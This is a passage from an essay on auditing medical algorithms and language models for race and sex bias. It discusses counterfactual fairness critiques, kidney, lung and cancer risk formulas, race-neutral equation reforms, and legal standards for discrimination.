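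An auditor then has two bad options. The first is to keep the patient's history and change only signs of race or sex, such as a name, a skin colour or a letter on a form. The second is to change the history too, which produces a different person. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add that signs alone can't explain why discrimination matters. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unkind and irrational, but it isn't the kind of wrong people worry about in sex discrimination, because earlobes have no social meaning.

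Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theories of race would allow the comparison. If races don't exist, as sceptics hold, there is nothing to change. If race is a social position, the auditor has the problem just described. That may leave only the theory that race is a set of inherited bodily traits, which they reject as scientifically outdated. They also point out that someone has to decide which imagined world is most similar to the real one, and that different choices can give opposite answers about the same decision.

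Part of their criticism does not apply to Kusner and colleagues' test, because they describe it as if it were an attribute swap. But they also ask how anyone knows what race does not affect, which is relevant to the causal version too.

The premise about social position is convincing for race but covers only part of what sex means in a hospital. Doctors' habit of taking women's pain less seriously may well be part of women's social position, but testosterone levels are not. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves distinguish sex as a social grouping from physical features such as hormones and chromosomes, and a clinical model's output can depend on either.

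### Changing what the system reads

James Greiner and Donald Rubin (2011) proposed a way around the problem, which is to vary the race that the decision-maker perceives rather than the patient's race itself. The change happens at the moment of perception, so the patient's life before then can stay as it was. Kohler-Hausmann sets out this proposal in detail before rejecting it.

This works especially well for a language model, because a researcher can observe both outcomes in the formula, apart from random variation. DeShawn's note only has to be one the model could receive, whether or not it describes who Keisha would have been.

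Two conditions of Greiner and Rubin's method can fail in these audits. First, it must not matter how the decision-maker learns the patient's race, but a model may react differently to a name that suggests the patient is Black than to the word "Black". Second, one decision-maker's answer must not depend on what the others were told. Copies of a model that discuss a case break this condition, so an auditor has to treat the whole team as a single decision-maker.

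Kohler-Hausmann argues that decision-makers interpret a person's other traits in light of their race. An employer may value the same high-school diploma differently for a Black and a white applicant, because segregation has made schools unequal. In a triage note, "tearful and short of breath" might suggest panic in a woman and heart trouble in a man. Changing the patient's sex therefore also changes what the other words convey, so the auditor has not isolated the effect of sex.

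Kohler-Hausmann is right about this, but the auditor has still learned that the model treats the same words differently. She also accepts that such experiments can be evidence of discrimination. She thinks they persuade people because most of us already believe that the two applicants, with those qualifications, deserve the same answer. An auditor of a triage model likewise needs a medical argument that both versions of the note should get the same triage level.

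Greiner and Rubin's reply thus justifies the attribute swap as a test of how a system responds to a signal, but it doesn't justify causal counterfactual fairness. They say that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events", and the causal test is supposed to correct for prior events, such as a nurse's understatement of a woman's pain.

According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), most researchers in causal inference now define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and they commonly equate this effect with discrimination. This would be a poor sole definition for a hospital to use, because the care-management program, which never received patients' race, would automatically pass an audit based on it.

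### Taking race apart

Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson (2014) give a causal meaning to statistics about race by asking how much of the health gap between Black and white people would remain if Black people had the same family and neighbourhood circumstances as white people. Their approach uses the fact that a city can change a neighbourhood, even though nobody can reassign a patient's race. Kohler-Hausmann also discusses their proposal.

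Suppose high blood pressure is uncontrolled in these shares of patients:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| In poor neighbourhoods | 40% | 35% |
| Elsewhere | 20% | 15% |
| Share living in poor neighbourhoods | 60% | 20% |
| Overall | 32% | 19% |

If only 20 percent of the Black patients lived in poor neighbourhoods, their overall rate would be 24 percent and the gap would shrink from 13 points to 5. This calculation doesn't require imagining any patient as a different race.

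It does assume that the 40 and 20 percent would stay the same. Kohler-Hausmann asks why they should in a society where Black people's circumstances had changed so much. This problem is serious for a national transformation but smaller for a local program. If a city rehoused a few hundred families, the rates among everyone else would probably hardly change, and researchers could check whether they had.

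In a related proposal, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) treat race as a "bundle of sticks" and study one stick at a time, such as name, dialect or neighbourhood. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the rest of the bundle may not stay the same when one stick changes. This hardly matters for an attribute swap, since the auditor is editing one patient's note, not changing society. But the auditor should report which component was changed, because a model's response to dialect, for example, could be larger or smaller than its response to race as a whole.

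The same idea makes some path-specific questions meaningful. An auditor can ask what a tool would have predicted if the nurse had recorded a woman's pain the way nurses record men's, without having to imagine the woman as a man. But as Phenomenal World (2019) points out, path-specific methods usually switch race itself between white and Black at the top of the diagram and follow the effects down. Full counterfactual fairness requires every path at once, so studying the components one at a time can't make it meaningful.

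Silva has little patience with the whole objection and calls one version of it a "zombie". According to that version, because race has many aspects and no single intervention obviously controls them all, no aspect of race can meaningfully be a cause. The conclusion doesn't follow. For a better treatment of causes with many parts, he points to research on obesity. People can lose ten kilograms through exercise, surgery or cancer, with very different effects on their health, so researchers have to specify which one they are studying.

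Silva's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks race is too complicated to be a cause, but it doesn't address Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that some of the supposed effects of race and sex are part of what race and sex are. It therefore removes a bad reason for rejecting the two tests, but isn't enough by itself to defend either.

### The same society, with one person changed

In *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023) defend the idea behind causal counterfactual fairness on philosophical grounds. They propose that a person is wrongfully discriminated against only if their chance of getting the same treatment would be different in at least one "nearby" world where they belong to another socially important group.

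The condition is necessary for discrimination but not sufficient. Suppose a company needs a Spanish speaker and rejects Simon, who isn't Hispanic, because he fails a language test. He would probably have passed if he had been Hispanic, so the test violates counterfactual fairness, but few people would call it unfair. Loi and colleagues can agree, because they don't say that every such difference in outcome is discrimination.

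In a nearby world, society and the social meanings of race and sex are the same as in ours. Only one person's group changes, along with whatever follows from that. This is a good reply to the worry about modularity. The meaning of sex might change if women in general were no longer less likely than men to apply to mathematics departments, but it would not change if one female patient were a man in a society that still treated women and men as it does now. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann concede something similar about religion, since one Catholic who skips Mass doesn't change what Catholicism is.

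This reply supports path-specific fairness less well. Path-specific fairness requires a patient whom sex affects as it would a man along one route and as it would a woman along the others, and no one in any nearby society is like that. An auditor interested in one route would do better to ask about the component directly, as with the nurse's pain score.

Loi and colleagues also avoid the question of whether the imagined man is the same person as the real woman, by comparing her with people who share all her features except her sex and whatever her sex affects. In the earlier blood-marker example, a woman with a background level of 18 would be compared with men whose background level is also 18. This makes sense, but the test was attractive partly because it seemed to be about her, and some of that appeal is lost. The comparison also depends on equations that no data can fully check. And if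 sex or race affects nearly everything in the record, few features are left to match on. The test could end up comparing women with men of the same age, which is close to a group comparison.

Loi and colleagues accept another limit. Some harms to women become visible only by comparison with a society that has completely different gender roles, or none. They don't count these harms as discrimination, though the harms could still be unfair. Their main reason is that no single institution can be held responsible for the whole history of gender, as a hospital can for its triage rule.

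### A first name in a triage note

The objection is weakest when the auditor changes only a name, because people change their names in real life without changing their bodies or histories.

Loi and colleagues describe Hans, a sexist employer in Germany, who rejects an Italian applicant called Andrea because he assumes Andrea is a woman. Andrea is a man, as is usual for that name in Italy. They say he has been wronged but not discriminated against, because Hans would also have rejected him if he had been a woman. A German woman called Andrea whom Hans rejects is a victim of discrimination, because as a man she would probably have had a name like Markus.

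Suppose two patients called Andrea, a woman and a man, arrive with chest pain. Their triage notes are identical and don't state their sex. A model treats both as women and rates them less urgent than it would rate a patient called Markus. Both may wait too long for the same reason, but the causal test detects unfair treatment because of sex only in the woman's case. An attribute swap that changes Andrea to Markus detects both errors, so it is the better test here, although it measures the effect of the name and not of sex alone.

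### Sex in a measurement that depends on body size

Loi and colleagues also imagine a factory that buys machines which only people at least 1.75 metres tall can operate. Many women lose their jobs. Each would have had a better chance of keeping hers as a man, because she would probably have been taller. An attribute swap would not detect this, because the factory doesn't consider anyone's sex.

Hospitals can make the same mistake with measurements of the body. Suppose a tool refers patients for treatment if their aorta, the body's main artery, is at least 40 millimetres wide. Suppose also that the aorta is 2 millimetres wider for every 10 centimetres of height, and that sex affects its width only through height:

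$$W = 0.2H + U$$

Here $W$ is the width of the aorta in millimetres, $H$ is height in centimetres, and $U$ is the part of the width that height doesn't explain, including any effect of disease. Suppose a woman is 165 centimetres tall and her aorta is 38 millimetres wide. Her $U$ is 5, and the tool doesn't refer her. Changing F to M doesn't change that result. But if she would have been at least 175 centimetres tall as a man, her aorta would have been at least 40 millimetres wide, and the tool would have referred her.

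The developer could fix this with a tool that subtracts $0.2H$ and uses only $U$. The patient's result would then be the same whatever height she would have been as a man, so the auditor doesn't need to know that height. The new tool passes the attribute swap and the causal test, and it doesn't need the patient's sex as an input.

Replacing sex with one of its components, height, works well here whatever one's theory of gender. The relationship between height and the aorta doesn't depend on social meaning, and because there are tall women and short men, the hospital can check the 2-millimetre figure within each sex. If sex also affected the aorta through hormones, adjusting for height would not be enough, and the auditor would again have to imagine the woman as a man.

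### Ancestry in a genetic risk score

A genetic risk score adds up many small differences in DNA:

$$S = \sum_j \beta_j g_j$$

Here $g_j$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ that the patient carries (0, 1 or 2), and $\beta_j$ is the weight the developer gives that variant.

Suppose a patient scores 12. The software compares her score with those of other people of the ancestry ticked on her form and reports that she is in the 80th percentile. If she ticks a different box, it reports the 60th percentile, because 12 is less unusual in that population. This swap is a sensible test of the software because it shows how much the label changes the result.

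It doesn't show what would have happened if she had had different ancestors, because her DNA would have been different too. A causal test would have to replace every $g_j$ that depends on ancestry, leaving hardly any of her own values in the sum. The biology makes the comparison harder here, although Kasirzadeh and Smart thought that a biological theory of race might be the only one that allowed it. Ancestry also isn't the same as race, since someone who ticks "Black" may have ancestors from several continents.

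None of the replies makes the causal test work in this case. An auditor could change one variant at a time, but that would only recover the developer's weights. Matching the patient with people who share the features that ancestry doesn't affect would leave almost no genetic information to match on. It would be more useful to check whether the reported risks are calibrated within each ancestry group.

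### Do group comparisons escape the problem?

Comparing rates between groups requires only real patients, so it avoids the question of who an imagined patient would be. But someone still has to decide which group each patient belongs to. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that researchers have argued at length about what fairness between groups requires but paid very little attention to what a group is.

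Courts have faced this question. In a 2015 case about traffic stops in Alamance County, North Carolina, the US government's expert needed to know what share of drivers who broke traffic laws were Hispanic. He had two observers sit in parked cars and note which drivers looked Hispanic. As Kohler-Hausmann recounts, the judge excluded this evidence because it relied on the observers' "subjective views", and the government lost the case.

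Hospital staff sometimes record a patient's race by looking, and the patient might choose a different category. Sex is usually easier to record, but an F on a form may mean sex at birth, legal sex or the patient's own description, and these can differ.

Errors in these records can bias a comparison even when the groups are large. Kohler-Hausmann cites research by Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner, who found that Americans' recorded race can change over time, and that successful people are more likely to be reclassified as white. Suppose 300 of 1,000 Black patients and 200 of 1,000 white patients have a bad outcome, a gap of 10 percentage points. If staff record 100 of the Black patients who did well as white, the rates become 300 in 900 and 200 in 1,100, and the gap grows to about 15 points even though nobody's care has changed.

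Group comparisons, attribute swaps and causal models all need definitions of race and sex. The choice of definition is much easier to handle in a group comparison than in a counterfactual, because the auditor can calculate the gap once with the patients' own descriptions and once with the staff's, and publish both.

The constructivist objection also applies when auditors adjust a comparison to make the groups more alike. Kohler-Hausmann describes court cases in which experts tried to isolate race by comparing only "similarly situated" people. In a hospital, an auditor might compare Black and white patients with the same insurance, neighbourhood and history of specialist care. If unequal access to specialists is one way race affects health, the adjustment can remove the disparity the auditor was looking for. Auditors can't use statistics to settle which differences to adjust for, because the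 choice depends on which differences the hospital should be held responsible for.

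## When race or sex should change a medical decision

Before running a swap test, an auditor has to decide whether race or sex should matter for the patient. Some economists argue that doctors should use any attribute that improves a prediction. Critics answer that race is a poor stand-in for biology, and that formulas that include it have delayed care for Black patients. Neither side is right about every formula, so each one has to be judged separately.

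### Why a better risk estimate helps patients

Suppose a scan is worth having for anyone with at least a 10 percent chance of a disease. Two groups of 1,000 people each have identical records, but 40 people in the first group are ill and 120 in the second. A score that leaves out group membership gives everyone a risk of 8 percent, so nobody gets a scan. A score that includes it gives risks of 4 and 12 percent, so doctors scan the second group and find 120 cases.

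Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023) argue in general terms, in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, that if doctors want the best expected result for each patient, they should use every variable that changes the probability of illness, and that race is "not a particularly special covariate". The extra information can't make the best decision worse on average, because a doctor could always ignore it. They also consider a second period, in which prevention can address the causes of a disparity, and reach the same conclusions.

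The argument holds even if race doesn't cause the disease. Pollution or poor access to doctors could explain the whole difference in risk, and the people in the higher-risk group would still need the scan.

Using race or sex in a model's predictions requires accurate labels. If doctors diagnose only half of women's heart attacks, a model trained on those diagnoses with sex as an input will estimate women's risk at half its true level and recommend fewer tests for them.

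The gain is also smaller than one might expect. Using net benefit, the value of testing a person whose risk is $p$, when testing becomes worthwhile at a risk of $t$, is

$$\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

measured in cases found. For the 1,000 people at 12 percent, this comes to about 22 cases, even though 120 of them are ill, because the other 880 have a scan they don't need. An attribute mostly changes decisions for people whose risk is near the threshold, and they have the least to gain or lose from the decision.

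*Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* compares risk models for breast cancer, lung cancer and cardiovascular disease with and without race. Without race, the predictions were substantially miscalibrated across racial and ethnic groups. But at least 95 percent of people would have received the same decision either way, and the overall benefit of including race was small. An auditor who looked only at calibration would probably overestimate the harm of leaving race out.

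How the hospital uses the prediction also matters. An article in Inverse distinguishes compensation, such as giving kidneys to patients so that everyone has an equal chance of living equally long, from reward, such as giving them to those who would live longest. By this distinction, a hospital could use predictions that differ because of people's circumstances or biology for compensation but not for reward. So a prediction that Black patients will die sooner could justify seeing them earlier, but not moving them down a waiting list.

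### What race stands in for

The best-known criticism of using race in clinical formulas is *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020), which argues that these formulas "propagate race-based medicine" and that many of them may steer care away from minority patients and toward white patients.

Part of the criticism of using race in clinical formulas is that self-identified race gives only a rough idea of a person's DNA. *Research supports moving away from race as a risk factor* (2025) describes a study of about 2 million common genetic variants in more than 230,000 Americans, in which researchers found gradients of genetic variation within each self-identified racial group. Some patients also don't fit a single racial category. AAFP's *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools* mentions a published case of a multiracial patient who was confused by the need to identify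 with one race. If a formula included race, her choice would change her result.

Manski and colleagues can accept all of this, because race can help predict illness even if it does so roughly. Manski told The EDU Ledger that racial categories miss nuances but that using them helps overall. He and Mullahy think doctors will need race only until they can measure the things it is linked to, such as exposure to pollution. Their critics Jones and Cerdeña reply that doctors' use of race makes people think race is real and encourages its use elsewhere. That harm is hard to measure, and an audit of one tool wouldn't detect it.

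A more serious problem for an audit is that a race term can serve two different purposes. In a risk score, it can raise the estimated risk for people who get a disease more often. In a formula that interprets a measurement, it can change which results count as normal. The older heart-risk equations used race to adjust estimated risk. AAFP quotes an example in which a 40-year-old Black man who didn't smoke had a higher predicted risk than a 40-year-old white man who did. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* says this correction could lead doctors to prescribe statins disproportionately to Black patients, who might then be overtreated rather than neglected. The kidney and lung formulas adjusted what counted as normal, which could lead doctors to mistake the effects of past neglect for ordinary variation.

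### Kidney function with and without race

Glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. Earlier studies found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR, so the standard equation raised the estimate for Black patients.

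*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared this equation with alternatives in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. The label was unusually good because each participant's GFR had been measured directly from how fast the body cleared an injected substance. The table shows each equation's median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

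| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Creatinine, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| Creatinine, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, with race term | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 1.9 |

Refitting the equation divided the error between the groups but didn't reduce the gap. An equation without race gives the same estimate to any two people of the same age, sex and creatinine level. If the true GFRs of such people differ on average by race, no coefficients can make the estimate right on average for both groups. When Inker and colleagues varied the weight of Black participants in the data used to fit the equation from 0 to 100 percent, error moved from one group to the other but the gap stayed the same.

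Removing race therefore made accuracy less equal between groups, but it also changed which groups face which kind of error. Overestimating kidney function hides disease and delays referral, while underestimating it can lead to overdiagnosis, or to a doctor needlessly withholding a drug that is unsafe for people with weak kidneys. Black Americans already have a disproportionate share of kidney failure, so there is a good argument that delay was the worse error for them. AMA's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care* cites an estimate that, without the race adjustment, 3.3 million more Black Americans would reach the threshold for stage 3 kidney disease, and 31,000 more would become eligible for transplant evaluation.

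The old GFR equation fails the attribute-swap test because changing "Black" to "white" changes every estimate, while the new one passes. The old equation's use of race was visible without an audit. A kidney specialist says in HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) that laboratory reports before 2021 typically gave two values, one for Black patients and one for everyone else.

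The old equation does better on equalized odds if measured GFR is the standard. With a gap of 7.6, the race-free equation will tend to put more Black patients with adequate kidney function below any given cut-off, and to miss more patients of other races whose GFR is below it. Demographic parity isn't a sensible target for a disease that is more common in one group, although it would show that dropping race raised the share of Black adults classed as having kidney disease.

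Whether an equation meets causal counterfactual fairness depends on why creatinine differs by race. Suppose race affects creatinine through diet or body composition, without affecting the kidneys. The race-free equation then resembles Tool 1 in the blood-marker example, because the same woman with the same kidneys would get a different estimate if she were white. A race term is meant to cancel the difference, as Tool 2 does, but it would do so exactly only if the difference were the same for everyone. If discrimination has also damaged Black patients' kidneys, full counterfactual fairness would require the estimate to leave out that damage, even though patients need an estimate that includes it.

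A blood test for cystatin C, another substance that kidneys clear, largely avoids this choice. The equation based on cystatin C alone was nearly unbiased in both groups without a race term, though less precise. Equations that combined it with creatinine and omitted race were more accurate than the race-free creatinine equation, with smaller differences between groups. Inker and colleagues note that wider use would need faster and cheaper testing. For a hospital that can afford the test, debating the race term in the creatinine equation is probably not worth the time.

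### Lungs compared with other people's lungs

In a lung-function test, a patient breathes out hard into a machine, and software compares the volume with the volume predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Under a common rule, a result is abnormal if it is lower than the results of 95 percent of such people. Older reference values also depended on race and were lower for Black patients.

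Suppose the software predicts that a man will breathe out 4.0 litres if he is recorded as white and 3.5 litres if he is recorded as Black. If he breathes out 3.0 litres, his result is 75 percent of the predicted volume in the first case and 86 percent in the second. Doctors may investigate a result of 75 percent but accept 86 percent as normal.

James Diao and colleagues used data on 369,077 people to compare the race-based reference values of 2012 with the race-neutral ones introduced in 2022. Both predicted respiratory outcomes about equally well (HealthDay, 2024). The economists want doctors to use race when it improves predictions, so this result weakens their argument here.

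The choice still has large consequences. Epocrates reports that the race-neutral values would increase diagnoses of nonobstructive impairment, in which the lungs hold too little air, by 141 percent among Black people and reduce them by 69 percent among white people. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans. Classifications of obstruction, such as asthma, would rise in both groups, however, by 110,000 among Black people and 2.1 million among white people (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2024).

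It is also unclear who gains from being classified as impaired. A veteran may get a pension, while an applicant to the fire service may lose the job. The calculations covered both uses, so the directional ratio from a swap test would mislead here unless the auditor counted them separately.

Race-specific reference values are awkward for anyone who relies on demographic parity because they produce equal selection rates among healthy people by construction. They compare each patient with healthy people of the same race, so they classify about 5 percent of healthy people in every group as abnormal. The score in Silva's example that measures how far patients are from the average for their own sex is similar.

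Suppose that polluted air has reduced lung volumes throughout one group. If researchers count people with mild damage as healthy when they collect the reference data, the expected volume falls too, and the results no longer show the damage. The false-positive rates still look equal, because the same reference values define who is healthy. The formula could also satisfy full counterfactual fairness, since it removes the effect of race on the score, including the effect of the pollution. The attribute swap detects the race term, which is the right thing to question, but it can't determine whether the difference in lung volume comes from harmless variation in body shape or from pollution. A path-specific test could separate these causes if somebody knew how much of the difference to assign to each.

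To check for equalized odds, an auditor would need a measure of lung disease that is independent of the breathing test, which rules out a diagnosis based on that test. Later hospital admissions or deaths might work.

### A cancer score that worked worse without race

Dropping race from an algorithm can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69 percent of them Black, and predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. About 1.5 percent of the Black participants and 1.3 percent of the white participants developed it.

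Doctors use family history to decide who needs early screening. But 7.2 percent of Black participants didn't know whether a close relative had had cancer, compared with 4.4 percent of white participants. Black participants were also less likely to report a relative with colorectal cancer, despite their higher cancer rate. When Zink and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, a recorded family history was associated with about 74 percent higher odds of cancer among white participants, but with no detectable difference among Black participants.

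They then built one model with the usual risk factors and another that added race and let the effect of family history depend on race. The table gives the second model's odds of cancer, relative to those of a white person with no known family history and otherwise identical risk factors.

| | No known family history | Known family history |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Black | 1.38 | 1.40 |

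The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk. Adding race improved calibration for both groups but barely changed how well the model ranked people by risk. The AUROC for Black participants rose only from 0.608 to 0.611. However, if doctors screened the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 74.4 percent of those screened would be Black under the race-adjusted model, compared with 66.1 percent under the race-blind one.

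These figures imply that the race-blind model selects about 48 percent of Black participants and 55 percent of white ones, while the race-adjusted model selects about 54 percent and 41 percent. An auditor who wanted equal selection rates would prefer the race-blind model, because its gap is 7 points rather than 12, even though it underestimates risk in the group with more cancer. The race-blind model would also do better on an attribute-swap test. The race-adjusted model fails that test because changing "white" to "Black" raises the odds by 38 percent for someone with no known family history and lowers them by 22 percent for someone with one.

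Equalized odds doesn't clearly favour either model, because a model that selects more people from one group usually finds more of that group's cancers but also sends more of its healthy members for tests. The race-adjusted model would probably fail causal counterfactual fairness. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher odds among Black participants partly to differences in screening, access to care and environment, so a Black woman might well have had a lower risk if she had been white. A counterfactually fair score would have to leave out that extra risk, and she might then miss her screening. The race-blind model could also fail, because race can affect smoking, screening history and its other inputs.

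Calibration and expected benefit therefore support using race here, although doing so fails tests that require invariance to race. I find the case for using race more persuasive because screening is a benefit, and the race-blind model gives too little of it to people at higher risk.

The result is more secure than its explanation. Zink and colleagues conclude that underreported family history is an important contributor, but a simple calculation suggests that underreporting alone would have little effect. Suppose that 8.4 percent of Black participants had a family history, the rate white participants reported, rather than the recorded 5.9 percent, and that it raised the odds by 80 percent whether or not it was recorded. Then about 2.7 percent of the Black participants with no recorded history would actually have one. That would reduce the apparent effect of family history from 80 percent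 to about 76 percent, but the observed effect was 2 percent. False reports of a family history would reduce it faster, but more than half of the positive answers would have to be wrong to bring it down even to 34 percent, the top of the 95 percent interval. Something else is probably involved, such as a real difference in how family history relates to risk in this population.

If records are less complete for one group, a model that ignores group will give the record the same weight for everyone. A blank under "previous illnesses" may indicate good health in a patient who has a regular doctor but be uninformative in a patient who doesn't. The better remedy is to fill in the missing information. Until a hospital does that, including race in the model may be less harmful than leaving it out, provided the outcome that the model predicts doesn't have the same gaps. Zink and colleagues give the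 same warning about biased labels.

### Why sex is often a different case

The race-free kidney equation still uses sex. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives it in full:

$$142 \times \min\left(\tfrac{C}{\kappa},1\right)^{\alpha} \times \max\left(\tfrac{C}{\kappa},1\right)^{-1.2} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}} \times 1.012 \text{ (if female)}$$

Here $C$ is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, $\kappa$ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and $\alpha$ is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. For a 60-year-old with a creatinine of 1.3, the result is about 47 for a woman and 63 for a man. The usual cut-off for kidney disease is 60, so changing the patient's sex from F to M removes the diagnosis.

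Few people object to considering sex when interpreting creatinine levels. Men have more muscle on average and so produce more creatinine, so the same level in the blood indicates worse kidney function in a woman. This mechanism is well understood and doesn't depend on how society treats women. The creatinine difference between racial groups never had an explanation that good. The same paper attributes it more to culture than to biology.

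But sex is only a stand-in for muscle here. Although biology makes the sex term more useful on average, a frail man or a woman who lifts weights will get a poor estimate. Cystatin C can help these patients too.

Laboratories likewise set a separate troponin limit for each sex, so that only about 1 percent of healthy people of that sex exceed it. With the limits described earlier, 16 for women and 34 for men, the rule fails an attribute swap for any reading in between, because changing the patient's recorded sex changes the result. A single limit of 34 would pass the swap but would miss women with heart damage whose readings fall between the two limits.

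The sex-specific limits do better on the group comparison. They give healthy women and healthy men the same false-positive rate, which a shared limit would not. However, equalized odds also requires equal sensitivity, which the limits don't guarantee. They also won't equalize selection rates if more of one sex have heart attacks. On the causal test they behave like Tool 2, passing to the extent that a woman with a reading just above 16 would have had a reading just above 34 if she were a man with the same heart damage.

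Passing the more suitable tests didn't ensure better care. In the ten-hospital trial, the new limits identified many more women with heart damage, but women still received about half as many treatments for coronary disease as men, and their outcomes didn't improve. A tool that interprets a woman's blood test correctly has no effect if staff don't act on the result.

### What happened after tools dropped race

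*The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026), a review by the health-policy research organization KFF, reports that more and more specialties and health-care institutions are giving up tools that use race. For The Record cites an earlier study that found 48 clinical calculators that used race, only seven of which had been modified to exclude it, including those for lung function, urinary infections (UTICalc) and the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean.

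Heart risk assessment has changed more recently. Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion piece by a doctor, says that the race-free PREVENT equations were the exception before March 2026 and have since become standard. In kidney medicine, international guidelines from 2024, quoted in Pharmacy Times (2026), state that race "should not be included as a covariate in an eGFR equation". But McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, reports that American health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly, so the same blood sample could still give different results in different places.

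Kidney transplants provide the best evidence on how changing a formula affects patients. Americans can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney when their estimated GFR falls to 20. A Black patient with an estimate of 22 under the old equation and 19 without the race term could not have started accumulating time until the disease got worse. In January 2023, the network that runs the national waiting list began to correct this. According to SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients, hospitals had to show that a patient's estimate had been above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or below without it. The network then backdated the patient's waiting time.

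More than 21,000 Black transplant candidates regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The transplant rate among Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change, then levelled off. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* reports that the rate rose both for patients listed before starting dialysis and for those listed afterwards. The policy was not randomized, and transplants became more common overall in those years, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the researchers accounted for other trends.

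These results measure the effect of giving patients back the waiting time they lost, which is a stronger remedy than changing the equation. They don't show whether the race-free equation has improved the health of the millions of people whose diagnosis it could change.

The remedy also depended on old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes one transplant centre with 274 eligible Black patients. Only 109 had regained waiting time by April 2024, and 104 lacked the required laboratory documents. Patients who rarely saw a doctor before their kidneys failed would be the least able to prove that the equation had delayed them. CU Anschutz reports that 32 percent of Black candidates' listings nationwide received a modification in the first year.

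### Which answers should stay the same, and who decides?

An auditor of a language model can turn these cases into test questions. Before changing the patient's race or sex in a question, the auditor should write down whether the answer ought to change and, if so, in which direction and by how much. The model should recommend the same pain relief for a broken wrist whatever the patient's race or sex. For a 60-year-old with a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL, it should give an eGFR of about 47 mL/min/1.73 m² for a woman and 63 for a man, regardless of race.

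An audit needs questions whose correct answer changes with the patient's sex, because a model can get a flip rate of zero by ignoring sex altogether. Most of the swap audits described earlier removed cases in which the attribute was medically relevant. That was right for measuring unjustified differences, but it left untested whether a model changes its answer when it should. A model that tells both 60-year-olds that their kidneys are fine has a flip rate of zero on that pair but misses the woman's disease. Instructing a model to disregard sex, as in the debiased prompt, could cause this mistake, so the auditor should rerun these questions after any attempt to remove bias.

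Adding race to the list of permitted differences should require stronger evidence than adding sex. The developer should show that race improves predictions of an outcome that doctors record equally well in every group, that no available measurement could replace it, and that the patients whose treatment changes are better off. The evidence so far reasonably supports using race in the colorectal score, although better records of family history might make it unnecessary. The race term in the kidney function equation reduced the gap in accuracy, but it delayed care, and cystatin C can largely replace it. Race-specific reference values for lung function fail the first requirement because they did not improve predictions of outcomes.

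The list will also go out of date. In 2025, an auditor might have expected a standard heart-risk score to change with the patient's race. Now that PREVENT, which doesn't use race, is the standard, a language model that still raises a Black man's risk because of his race is probably repeating an old formula from its training data. The Doris Duke Foundation's *Resources for Journalists* points to a database that auditors can start from, covering risk calculators, laboratory ranges, drug guidance and medical devices in which race plays a role. Each entry needs checking against current guidelines, because the database records what doctors have done, which isn't always what they should do.

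Specialists in each disease should propose entries for the list, statisticians should check them against outcomes in each group, and patients from the affected groups should have a say in which errors are worse. Statistics can't settle, for instance, whether delayed diagnosis of kidney disease is worse than overdiagnosis. Auditors shouldn't draw up the list alone, since few of them know why a troponin limit differs by sex. The developer shouldn't either, because it could excuse any failed test by declaring the difference relevant.

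CMSS (2023), a council of medical specialty societies, suggests guiding principles and a systematic way to assess each algorithm, and warns that societies may lack the data to model alternatives. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers criteria for keeping race or ancestry in a model and assigns specific decisions to specific leaders within a health system. Naming a responsible person is useful because that person then has to update the list when a formula changes.

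Experts will still disagree about some entries. The auditor can group those cases separately and report the results twice, once assuming the attribute should matter and once assuming it shouldn't. If a tool passes under only one assumption, the hospital will know which medical question it has to answer before relying on the tool.

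## What the law and health-system rules ask an audit to show

Even when there is a good medical reason for a tool to use race or sex, the hospital may have to defend that use to a regulator. US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deciding something because of a person's race, sex or other protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another without a good enough reason. An auditor will get some cases wrong by equating the attribute-swap test with a test for disparate treatment, or group metrics with tests for disparate impact, despite the resemblance.

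### When a changed answer is unlawful

If a triage model rates a patient as less urgent when an auditor changes "man" to "woman", and the rating shifts clearly more than it does when the auditor only paraphrases the text, the auditor has shown that the stated sex affected the result. Showing this is a large part of establishing a claim of disparate treatment.

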